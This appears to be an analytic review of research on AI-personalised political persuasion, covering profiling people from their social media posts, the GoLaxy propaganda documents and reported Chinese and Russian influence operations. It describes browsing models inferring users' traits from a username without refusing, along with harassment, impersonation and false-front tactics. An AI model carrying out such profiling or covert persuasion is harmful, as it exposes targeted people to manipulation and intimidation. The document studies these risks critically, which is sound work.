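*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested personalisation on a much larger scale. Across three experiments, 76,977 UK adults talked to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. The model argued for a chosen position, and conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100, and the researchers compared these ratings with those of people who had no persuasive conversation.

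The researchers personalised the conversations in three ways. First, they put the participant's initial rating and written explanation of it in the prompt. Second, they fine-tuned models on conversations accompanied by that information and nine further details, such as age and party. Third, they used a reward model, a second model that scores several possible replies so that the system can send the one predicted to persuade that participant most.

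Pooling all three methods, personalisation added 0.43 points, with a 95% interval from 0.22 to 0.64. No method added more than one point in any of the experiments. Other changes usually mattered more:

| Change | Added effect on opinion, in points |
|---|---|
| Personalisation | 0.43 |
| Asking for facts and evidence instead of using a basic prompt | 2.29 |
| Choosing replies with a reward model, open-source models | 2.32 |
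| Choosing replies with a reward model, leading commercial models | 0.63 |
| Using a newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one | 3.50 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.59 |
| Each additional checkable claim | 0.30 |

The GPT-4o figure reflects OpenAI's changes to the later stages of training, since the two versions are thought to be about the same size. The per-claim figure comes from comparing prompts that produced more or fewer claims, so it may not be purely causal. If it is, personalisation increases persuasion about as much as adding one and a half claims.

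The gain was small even though the models had each participant's own explanation of their view on the issue, which is more relevant than most of what they would have posted online. A year of posts about football and work may therefore not add much either. But the generic condition was also partly tailored, because the model could respond to whatever the participant said. Someone who sends Anna a single message about tariffs can't adapt to her replies, so prior information about her might matter more.

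Simply telling the model to be persuasive worked better than two strategies that involve adapting to the listener: moral reframing, which recasts an argument in terms of the listener's values, and deep canvassing, which relies on listening and exchanging personal experiences. Current models may carry out these strategies badly, so the result doesn't show that the strategies fail when people use them.

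### A single message, generic or tailored

*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) tested one-way messages in experiments on immigration (1,862 Americans) and politics in school teaching (1,819). GPT-4 wrote a message against each participant's existing view. For the tailored version, it received the participant's answers to questions about age, gender, race, religion, marital status, income, occupation, education, location, party and ideology, with instructions to use the answers without mentioning them.

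Persuasive messages generally moved attitudes by 2.5 to 4 percentage points, and tailored ones did no better than generic ones. Six-turn conversations weren't clearly more persuasive either, which conflicts with the UK study, where conversations with GPT-4o were 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message.

About 310 people read each kind of message in each experiment, enough to detect a difference of around 1.5 points. A gain as small as the 0.43 points in the UK would almost certainly have gone undetected. Detecting it would have taken roughly twelve times as many people, because the required sample size is inversely proportional to the square of the difference, and (1.5/0.43)² is about 12.

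The tailored messages also made much the same arguments as the generic ones. The researchers had GPT-4o summarise the main argument of each message in a sentence, converted the summaries into embeddings and found that those from different conditions overlapped strongly. The full texts formed separate groups, so the messages differed mainly in presentation. Argyle and colleagues regard this as a strength because differences in the quality of the arguments can't explain the result. But a persuader with information about Anna would probably benefit most from using it to choose a different argument. If one consideration would change her mind about tariffs, rewording another to suit her won't help much.

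In an earlier experiment, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024, *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*) put participants' personal data into GPT-4's prompt and also found no statistically significant advantage over untargeted messages. The psychologists Teeny and Matz warned against treating this result as conclusive. Hackenburg and Margetts agreed in *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), repeating that they had tested one model and one prompting method, and that better models or methods might produce an effect.

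### When tailoring misses

Some of the more positive evidence for tailoring comes from comparing messages that fit the reader with messages that fit somebody else. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, participants rated AI-written political messages as more persuasive when the messages matched their ideology. They were also willing to donate slightly more to politicians who used matching messages. But because the study compared liberal messages with conservative ones, the difference could come from a benefit when the message fits, a penalty when it doesn't, or both.

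The donation experiments in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* can separate the two, because they included generic appeals. Each participant saw six short posts for cancer charities and could divide ten cents between the charities and themselves. GPT-4.5 wrote half the posts and people wrote the rest. The researchers sorted participants into 24 groups by age, gender, political leaning and religiosity. An older, religious, right-leaning man would see some posts written for his group, some generic ones and some written for young, left-leaning women who weren't religious.

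In the first experiment, with 658 participants, false personalisation reduced donations, while accurate personalisation had no significant advantage over generic appeals. In the second, with 642 participants, accurately personalised appeals received an average of 13.7% of the ten cents, compared with 11.1% for generic appeals and 11.0% for falsely personalised ones. Accurate personalisation raised 23% more than generic appeals, but this was only a quarter of a cent more per post.

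The gain appeared only in the second experiment. Better AI writing can't explain this, because both experiments used the same AI-written posts, but the human writers changed. In the first experiment, people with academic training in behavioural science wrote for all 24 groups, while in the second, members of the public wrote for people like themselves and competed for a bonus. The change may have improved the human-written personalised posts. However, the gain did not differ significantly between human and AI posts, so the evidence for this explanation is weak.

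The six posts also competed for the same ten cents, so a personalised post could have taken money from the other charities without making anyone more generous. A campaign trying to win Anna's vote from a rival would still count that shift as a success, but it isn't the same as changing her mind about whether to give.

The penalty matters because anyone who profiles strangers will make mistakes. Suppose a tailored message gains g over a generic one when the profile is right and loses l when it is wrong. Tailoring pays off only if the profile is right more often than

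l / (g + l)

If a correct profile increases persuasion as much as a false one reduces it, tailoring helps on average only when the profile is right more than half the time. A model that guesses each of four attributes correctly 80% of the time, with independent mistakes, gets all four right only 41% of the time. However, the false profiles in the donation experiments were wrong about nearly everything, and a single mistake would probably reduce persuasion less.

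Tailoring can also backfire when the information is correct. Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026), in *Personalized to Persuade*, asked 407 people to decide on a budget for flood barriers in a fictional city. Experts recommended a budget, and an assistant based on GPT-5.4 then argued against them. The assistant told some participants that it would explain things using their background in a particular job, subject or hobby, and drew analogies from it. For others, it made the same arguments without the analogies.

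The plain, neutral assistant shifted people's confidence in the experts the most. Adding personal references made it less persuasive, and so did adding praise and emojis. With both added, it was about as persuasive as the plain version, but no more so. In every condition, most people who had approved the budget changed their decision, with no detectable difference between conditions.

This experiment tested a rather clumsy kind of personalisation. An analogy with gardening doesn't make an argument about flood barriers any stronger, and announcing the tailoring may have distracted people or made them suspicious. A model that picked the most relevant argument for each person without saying so might have been more persuasive.

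### Persuading with more information

A model can be more persuasive than a person even when the model has no special knowledge of the reader. In the first three experiments of *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, the researchers told the AI to persuade people with information. On UK policy issues, it moved opinions about 14 points on a 100-point scale. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved them 4.6 points less, even though they chose the issues and spent about eight hours preparing.

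The AI's main advantage seems to have been the amount it could write. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. After further coaching, which included practice against the AI, the debaters still lost to it by 4.1 points. Another version of the AI, limited to human length and speed, did no better than the coached debaters (a difference of 0.0 points, with an interval from −1.7 to +1.6).

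The limit cut the number of checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. The number of accurate claims alone accounted for 75%, so false claims seem to have helped too. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the limit changed the length, speed and content of the replies together, and the comparison across groups is a correlation between 13 averages.

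The researchers suggest several reasons why more claims might work better. Each claim could add a little, a long list could make the case look strong, or a longer list could be more likely to include an argument that appeals to a particular person. If the last explanation is right, quantity can partly replace knowledge of the reader, because readers will pick out the arguments that matter to them. Suppose a generic claim has a 5% chance of persuading Anna, and tailoring it to her raises this to 10%. Twelve tailored claims then have a 72% chance of including at least one that works, while 37 generic claims have an 85% chance.

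The human persuaders' accounts also suggest that adapting to the listener adds little. They said that in 71% of their conversations they had relied more on stories, the other person's values or attentive listening than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than the fact-based ones, but the comparison wasn't randomised, because the persuaders chose their own approach.

Information also increased donations. In the fourth experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 gave people concrete facts about what their money would achieve for Save the Children. They donated 14.7 pence more out of a £1 bonus than people who had talked to professional fundraisers. No effect on donations was detectable when the researchers offered participants a new £1 about four and a half months later. The AI's effect on political opinions also shrank, from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months. If a 0.43-point gain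 from personalisation faded at the same rate, less than a tenth of a point would remain.

### How the results fit together

| Experiment | What the writer knew about the reader | Outcome | Gain over a generic message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live debates | Six demographic details | Agreement from 1 to 5 | 48.7% higher odds (−2.9% to +127.6%) |
| UK conversations | Opinion and reasons, sometimes with nine more details | Agreement from 0 to 100 | 0.43 points (0.22 to 0.64) |
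| Messages on immigration and schools | Demographics, party and ideology | Policy attitudes | None detected |
| Donation appeals | Age group, gender, politics and religiosity | Share of ten cents | None detected in the first experiment, 2.6 percentage points in the second |
| Flood-barrier advice | Job, studies or hobbies | Confidence in experts | Less persuasive |

Most of these results are consistent with personalisation having a small but real benefit. A study with 77,000 people would detect it, while studies with a few hundred people per condition would usually miss it and occasionally overestimate it. The interval from the live debates includes both a negligible gain and a very large one, so it doesn't contradict the UK result. The flood-barrier experiment is the exception, probably because it made the tailoring obvious.

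The larger benefit in the live debates may still be real, and the short messages could explain it. Salvi and colleagues told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage, so it had room for very few arguments and the choice of arguments mattered. They found no meaningful difference in style between the personalised and generic versions, and suspect that GPT-4 raised different issues when it was given information about the other person. An experiment that varied both message length and the information given about the reader would test this.

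Comparisons without random assignment can make personalisation look more effective than it is. Yazan and colleagues describe a series of political experiments by Lin and colleagues in which the chatbot was given participants' political preferences. In a later analysis of the first three experiments, personalisation came out as the most effective strategy. But when a fourth experiment randomly assigned some participants to a chatbot that didn't personalise, the two versions did not differ significantly in persuasiveness.

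*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies with 17,422 participants and found no overall difference in persuasiveness between models and people, though results varied widely between studies. It also leaves open whether tailored messages persuade more, because only one of its twelve estimates involved personalisation, and that estimate came from Salvi's debates.

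### Why the gain might be small

Personalisation can only help if different people respond to different messages and the model can tell who will respond to what. A simple calculation shows how these two conditions combine. Suppose a model can choose among k messages that work equally well on average. Anna's response to each one differs from the average by a random amount with standard deviation τ, and the model's predictions of those differences have a correlation of r with the truth. If it always picks the message with the best prediction, the average gain is

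gain = r × τ × m(k)

where m(k) is the expected value of the largest of k draws from a standard bell curve. For eight messages, m(k) is 1.42, so a gain of 0.43 points means that r × τ is about 0.3.

That could mean that the model predicts perfectly what will work on each person but that people hardly differ, with a τ of 0.3 points. Or people could differ ten times as much, with a τ of 3 points, while the model predicts poorly, with an r of 0.1. The difference matters for targeted manipulation because more information about Anna would be useless in the first case, whereas in the second, raising r from 0.1 to 0.3 would triple the gain to about 1.3 points.

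Hackenburg and colleagues take their result as support for theories in which people respond to messages in similar ways. But the result also fits with people responding differently, because the study measured only the final gain. Sending many people several messages each from the same set would let researchers directly estimate how much responses differ.

Salvi and colleagues expect that personality traits or moral values would work better than demographics. According to Yazan and colleagues, Teeny and Matz argue that tailoring to a trait shouldn't help if the person doesn't care about it. For example, Anna's opinion on tariffs may be related to her dislike of big companies but not to her being 45. Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky tailored political ads to personality in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (2024), and Salvi and colleagues describe the resulting advantage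 as slight. Richer information may therefore help, but the evidence so far doesn't point to a dramatic improvement.

### The missing test with real histories

Most of these studies gave models people's questionnaire answers. Robert West, one of Salvi's co-authors, said in EPFL's *AI's new power of persuasion* that the six details were only a proxy for what a model could learn about someone from social media. He compared the technology to "Cambridge Analytica on steroids", after the company notorious for using Facebook data in political campaigns. But Salvi's experiment used no social media data, so it can't show how much more persuasive such data would make a model.

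Work with real histories has not yet fully tested whether messages that a model writes from a person's history persuade that person. Cima and colleagues put ten of a user's Reddit posts in the prompt, but strangers judged the replies. In a study on r/ChangeMyView, the intended readers responded, but the models writing the messages saw only five inferred attributes. *Learning to Retrieve User History and Generate User Profiles* used posters' real histories to predict which comments would persuade them, but its models didn't write any messages.

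An AI assistant's memory could be more useful than public posts, because it can include someone's private questions and their reactions to earlier arguments. *MERIT* (2026) describes an insurance sales system that keeps this kind of record. For each persona, it stores past conversations, an estimate of persuadability, the concessions made in negotiation and how well each strategy has worked. The model can use this record without further training. The flood-barrier experiment comes closest to testing an assistant's memory on people, but its assistant knew only a person's job, subject or hobby.

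No published trial seems to have randomly varied whether a model was given a person's real post history or assistant memory and then measured how much that person's opinion changed. Such a trial could recruit people who agree to share their posts and give each a message based on their own history, a stranger's history or no history. Asking for their opinions again a month later would show whether any gain in persuasion lasted.

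Judging from the margin of error in the UK study, the trial would need tens of thousands of participants to detect another gain of half a point. About a thousand would probably be enough to detect a gain of three points, which would make real histories a much more serious concern than questionnaire answers.

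## Profiling from public posts and its use in influence campaigns

To use a person's posts to influence them, someone would have to collect the posts, infer something useful from them, write a message, and get the person to read it and believe it. Language models have made the first three steps easy, although the resulting profiles can be crude. Getting people to read and believe the message is still hard. In one well-documented Chinese campaign, fake accounts made tens of thousands of posts that drew almost no response. The campaign also harassed and impersonated individual critics, which may have done more damage than its propaganda.

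### Inferring traits from a username

Many platforms now restrict bulk downloads of posts or charge for them, but a model that can browse the web can look people up one at a time. In *Web-Browsing LLMs Can Access Social Media Profiles and Infer User Demographics*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2025) gave models only a username on X and asked for the owner's gender, age group, social class and politics. GPT-4o, o3 and a browsing version of Llama 3 8B all retrieved posts, bios and profile pictures, and none refused.

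The researchers tested the models on two sets of accounts. They created 48 fake accounts, one for each combination of four age groups, two genders, two political leanings and three social classes, and posted 30 tweets written by GPT-4o from each. The other set contained 1,384 real accounts whose owners had given their own details in a 2018 survey. The researchers tried Llama only on the fake accounts, where it did poorly on nearly everything and never labelled an account as female.

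On the real accounts, the two OpenAI models were most accurate on gender and least accurate on politics. GPT-4o was more accurate than o3 on politics and social class, and o3 was more accurate on age. Accuracy was above 50% for every trait, except for o3 on politics. Alizadeh and colleagues describe this as substantially better than chance, since three of the four questions had three or four possible answers.

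That comparison is too generous, because some answers were much more common than others. "Adult" covered ages 25 to 64, and the median age in the original survey sample was 33, so a program that always answered "adult" would probably have been right more than half the time. The researchers also merged three middle classes into one and counted people who were somewhat liberal, moderate or somewhat conservative as "moderate". A model could therefore score above 50% without learning anything from the posts. Even a correct answer of "moderate" might not help a campaign, because it wouldn't show whether Anna leans left or right.

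The models may also be biased against people who post little. On the fake accounts, the GPT models were less accurate about women's age and social class than men's. That gap largely disappeared on the real accounts, which were older and more active. But X had suspended 21 of the fake accounts, leaving 27, which is too few to establish a bias. Activity can't explain every gap, since GPT-4o was significantly worse at identifying conservatives' politics on the real accounts too.

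The suspended accounts provide a stronger reason for caution. Only their names and pictures were still visible, yet the models still made predictions, and those for gender and politics were about as accurate as for the other accounts. The models may have been guessing from a first name or a photo. A manipulator who received such a profile could not easily tell that it was a stereotype, and the donation experiments showed that a message that fits the wrong person can do worse than a generic one. Nobody has reported how accurate the profiler in the Zurich experiment was.

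Alizadeh and colleagues recommend that AI companies restrict profiling in public products and keep it available for approved research. This would make casual profiling harder, but it would do little to stop a government agency that scrapes posts itself and runs a downloadable model on its own computers.

### What the GoLaxy documents show

In August 2025, GoLaxy, a Beijing company founded by the Chinese Academy of Sciences, became the best-known example of AI propaganda based on personal profiles. Vanderbilt University researchers Brett Goldstein and Brett Benson had obtained 399 pages of its internal documents. The source appears to have been an employee unhappy about wages and working conditions, according to The New York Times' *China Turns to A.I. in Information Warfare* (2025).

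In the documents, GoLaxy describes a "Smart Propaganda System" that collects posts from Weibo, WeChat, X and Facebook, builds profiles of individuals and quickly produces content to counter views that Beijing dislikes. The company claims to have profiles of 117 current and former members of the US Congress and to track more than 2,000 other American public figures. In The Record's *The GoLaxy papers*, Goldstein said that a decade ago he would have sorted people into types using 10 or 20 variables, but that generative AI can create personas that are "in theory, tailored to the individual".

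There is much less evidence about how GoLaxy has used this system. The documents describe a campaign in Hong Kong, where the company identified about 180,000 Twitter accounts and spread messages playing down opposition to the 2020 security law. Before Taiwan's 2024 election, it recommended messages that would exploit divisions among voters. But The New York Times found it unclear whether GoLaxy had used the system to write and distribute targeted propaganda automatically. The documents don't show how detailed the American profiles are. Former US officials said they had seen no evidence of a GoLaxy campaign in the United States.

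*Outsourcing Influence* (Ohlberg, 2026), a study of China's opinion-management industry, also reports limited capabilities. Researchers who examined the fake accounts identified in the files found that they were at an early stage and not yet running sophisticated campaigns. Fully autonomous systems seemed to be mostly in testing. GoLaxy had also struggled to create personas on platforms such as Facebook and was short of money. Making each persona behave like a real user helps it escape detection but takes more work, which reduces the advantage of automation.

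GoLaxy denied running a bot network, profiling people psychologically or doing any work related to Hong Kong or elections. It said its products relied mainly on open-source data. After the newspaper contacted it, the company removed references to its national security work from its website, which makes the denial less convincing but doesn't show that the system works.

Axios could not independently verify the documents (*Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era*, 2025). Goldstein and Benson have since made them public in *The GoLaxy Documents*, so anyone can check what they contain. Even if the documents are genuine, GoLaxy had an obvious reason to exaggerate, because it sells propaganda tools to officials. Most of the dated documents are from 2020, 2022 and 2023, so they provide little evidence of what GoLaxy could do with current models.

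Goldstein and Benson called this kind of propaganda "operational" and "sophisticated". The documents are good evidence that GoLaxy collected data on individuals and wanted to target them, but poor evidence that it persuaded anyone. Goldstein and Benson wrote in an essay in The Salt Lake Tribune (2025) that the company's active deployments appeared to be confined to the Indo-Pacific.

### A better-documented campaign

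The evidence is stronger for a campaign described in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026). A ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked the model to polish internal reports on what the user called "cyber special operations". OpenAI's investigators could read these reports and look for the posts they described, so they didn't have to rely entirely on the operators' claims.

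In mid-October 2025, the user asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, who became prime minister that month. The model refused. About two weeks later, the user returned with a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had gone ahead without ChatGPT. The report mentioned an unusual hashtag, which the investigators found on X, Pixiv and Blogspot from late October, alongside memes on the plan's themes.

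Hardly anyone saw the campaign's posts. No YouTube video that the investigators found had more than four views, and the most popular meme on Pixiv had 108. Some posts had probably disappeared before the investigators looked, since the user admitted that platforms had removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts within days. But by the operators' own figures, their wider work also drew little engagement. The operation claimed 300 staff in one province alone, yet one unit reported that fewer than 150 of its more than 50,000 posts on over 200 Western platforms, or under 0.3%, received over 300 shares or comments.

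The attacks on individuals are more worrying. The user described provoking a Chinese dissident, Hui Bo, into arguments on X and then filing thousands of complaints about his replies. The operators also claimed to have created dozens of accounts resembling his, so that people searching for him would find the fakes. OpenAI couldn't confirm who was responsible, but X had restricted Hui's account by late November 2025, and copies of it appeared in search results. The investigators also found five Bluesky accounts that appeared to impersonate him, all created on the same day.

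The user's reports also claimed that some dissidents had lost followers, posted less or given up altogether. Operators, like GoLaxy, have reasons to exaggerate their successes. However, these claims are easier to believe than a claim to have changed public opinion, because the operators pressured only a few people and also used threats offline.

AI profiling played some part in this. The reports mention using AI to monitor and profile targets, translate and write. They also describe experiments with DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, which anyone can download. But none of the published examples is an argument adapted to the target's opinions. The tactics involved people's families, employers and landlords, or quarrels among dissidents. Someone who wants to frighten Anna into silence needs to know what she is afraid of losing, and that may be easier to learn from her posts than what would change her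 mind about tariffs.

### Cheap messages and scarce attention

There is a serious argument that AI persuasion is dangerous because it is so cheap, even if each message does little. A campaign's cost per persuaded voter is

cost per persuaded voter = cost of getting one person to engage / share of those people who change their minds

For example, if a campaign spends $5 to get each person into a conversation and one in ten changes their mind, each persuaded voter costs $50. Using a model that writes for almost nothing reduces only part of the $5, because the campaign still has to pay to get people's attention.

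*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) compared chatbots based on Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet with videos of human advocates and real campaign ads, in two experiments with 10,417 people. The chatbots were about as persuasive as the human advocates. In the first experiment, a conversation about immigration moved attitudes by 0.36 points on a five-point scale, and a three-minute video moved them by 0.35. Five weeks later, the effects were 0.21 and 0.20.

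Chen and colleagues estimated that persuading one voter costs $48 to $74 with a chatbot and $100 with traditional methods, including the cost of reaching people. That saving is useful for a campaign but not transformative. They also found that traditional methods were much easier to scale up, because a campaign can always buy more advertising but can't easily get millions of voters to chat with a bot. They concluded that chatbots probably didn't yet pose a substantial threat, although this could change as models improve and more people use them. Newer models are more persuasive, so the cost may already be lower for people who engage.

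Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, also sees attention as the main obstacle, and argues that getting it is harder than being persuasive. In the experiments, researchers pay people to talk to a chatbot, whereas Anna can scroll past. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, goes further, arguing that if campaigns and intelligence agencies around the world have had access to superhuman persuaders, the results should be visible by now. He finds no evidence of them. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, also thinks that AI's advantage over professionals probably doesn't carry over to the real world, but stresses how hard it is to know.

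The evidence from influence campaigns mostly supports the sceptics. OpenAI describes a Russian operation in which some AI-generated posts received tens of thousands of views and others from the same batch received almost none. The main difference was probably the popularity of the accounts that posted them. The large UK study also supports the sceptics, since personalisation made conversations only about 5% more persuasive. A campaign could gain as much by raising the share of people who read its messages from 20% to 21%.

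However, a lack of visible results is only weak evidence that influence campaigns have no effect. An ordinary poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about three points, so a one-point shift in opinion caused by a covert campaign would be very hard to detect, and even harder to trace to the campaign. The public also learns mainly about the operations that companies catch, and the ones they miss may be more effective. The evidence supports Tadepalli's claim that nobody has shown AI persuasion working on a large scale outside experiments, but not his stronger claim that it doesn't work there.

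A persuader that people already talk to every day, such as an AI assistant, would have less trouble getting their attention. So far, though, there is little sign that this makes covert persuasion powerful, since the chatbot in Kalla's eight-week experiment barely changed anyone's views.

### What a false identity adds

A chatbot that pretends to be human doesn't seem to argue more convincingly once the conversation has started. Chen and colleagues had the same chatbot introduce itself as a person to some participants and as an AI to others. The difference in persuasion was 0.00 points immediately afterwards, with a standard error of 0.033, and 0.02 points after five weeks. Some participants may not have believed they were talking to a person, which would have made any difference harder to detect.

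A false identity could still help start a conversation. Anna might ignore a labelled bot but answer someone who appears to be a fellow member of her forum, and many forums would remove the bot anyway. The operator doesn't need to know anything about Anna for this to work. The persona only has to look like a forum member, and language models already imitate ordinary users well enough to fool many readers, even when they fail to reproduce a particular person's style.

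OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published in October 2026, describes two operations that used false identities. In the first, Russian operatives ran a "Social Research Center" in Latin America through an invented person called Mia Clark. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that the centre recruited local researchers, who apparently worked in good faith without knowing who was behind it. The operatives mainly tried to damage Ukraine's reputation in the region. In the second, Iranian operatives placed almost 100 articles under the names of journalists who didn't exist.

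Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports that OpenAI rated the Russian operation Category 5 on a six-point scale of impact, the highest rating it has given to an operation it disrupted. The rating is evidence that such campaigns can have an effect, but it doesn't measure how many people changed their minds, and AI may have contributed little to the impact. The operatives used ChatGPT mostly to write reports for their superiors, and much of the centre's published work was original research by its employees. Readers and staff trusted an institution that looked real, and nothing suggests that the operatives tailored messages to individual readers.

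Groups of false accounts can also discourage people from expressing their opinions. If ten accounts posing as Anna's neighbours tell her that everyone supports a tariff, she may keep her own opinion but decide not to express it. Most of the controlled trials of tailoring would miss this effect, because they measured how one message or conversation changed a person's private view. Ohlberg points out that even simple bot networks can censor a discussion by flooding it or reporting posts in bulk.

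Fraud is another exception to the argument about attention, because a scammer needs only a few victims. A reply rate of one in a thousand could be profitable for a scammer but would be useless to most political campaigns. OpenAI describes one network that often targeted American men in their forties who worked in medicine, and approached them by replying to their posts about golf. This is a very basic use of someone's post history, meant to start a conversation rather than to win an argument.

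Finally, an impersonator may have aims other than persuading the imitated user. Someone convincingly posing as Anna could insult her friends or endorse a candidate she dislikes. The copies of Hui Bo's account used his name and picture, and OpenAI doesn't report any attempt to imitate his writing. Language models could make such copies harder to recognise by imitating the person's writing, even from only a few past posts.

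### What EU law covers

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limits profiling. Alizadeh and colleagues note that people have a right to know about it and to object. The newer Regulation (EU) 2024/900 on political advertising is much stricter about targeting, and most of it has applied since October 2025.

Under this regulation, anyone who uses personal data to target online political advertising must have collected the data from the person concerned and obtained their explicit, separate consent to its use for political advertising. Even with consent, they may not use profiling based on sensitive data, which includes political opinions, religion and ethnicity. Some messages that parties and similar groups send to their own members and subscribers are exempt. A campaign that scraped Anna's posts, inferred her politics and sent her a matching advertisement would break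 these rules.

It is less clear whether these rules cover an unpaid comment by a false account. The definition of political advertising doesn't strictly require payment, because it also covers messages that an organisation normally produces in-house or as part of a political advertising campaign, if they come from a political actor or are designed to influence an election, a referendum or legislation. Opinions that people express in a personal capacity are exempt, but a party employee posing as an ordinary voter isn't really speaking in a personal capacity. The employee's comment would therefore probably count as political advertising, and so might one written by a foreign agency to influence an election. A comment meant only to damage Ukraine's reputation, and not to influence a vote or legislation, probably wouldn't.

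The rules would be hard to enforce against such a comment. The regulation relies heavily on the companies that sell political advertising to label it and keep records, but a platform that hosts a comment for free isn't selling anything. For the same reason, a fake account can avoid the ban on selling political advertising services to most foreign sponsors in the three months before an election. The authorities would also have to find out who controlled the account and show that its operator had used Anna's data to target her or choose the message. The Digital Services Act, a separate EU law, is more useful here because it requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks that fake accounts pose to elections, whether or not anyone paid for the posts.
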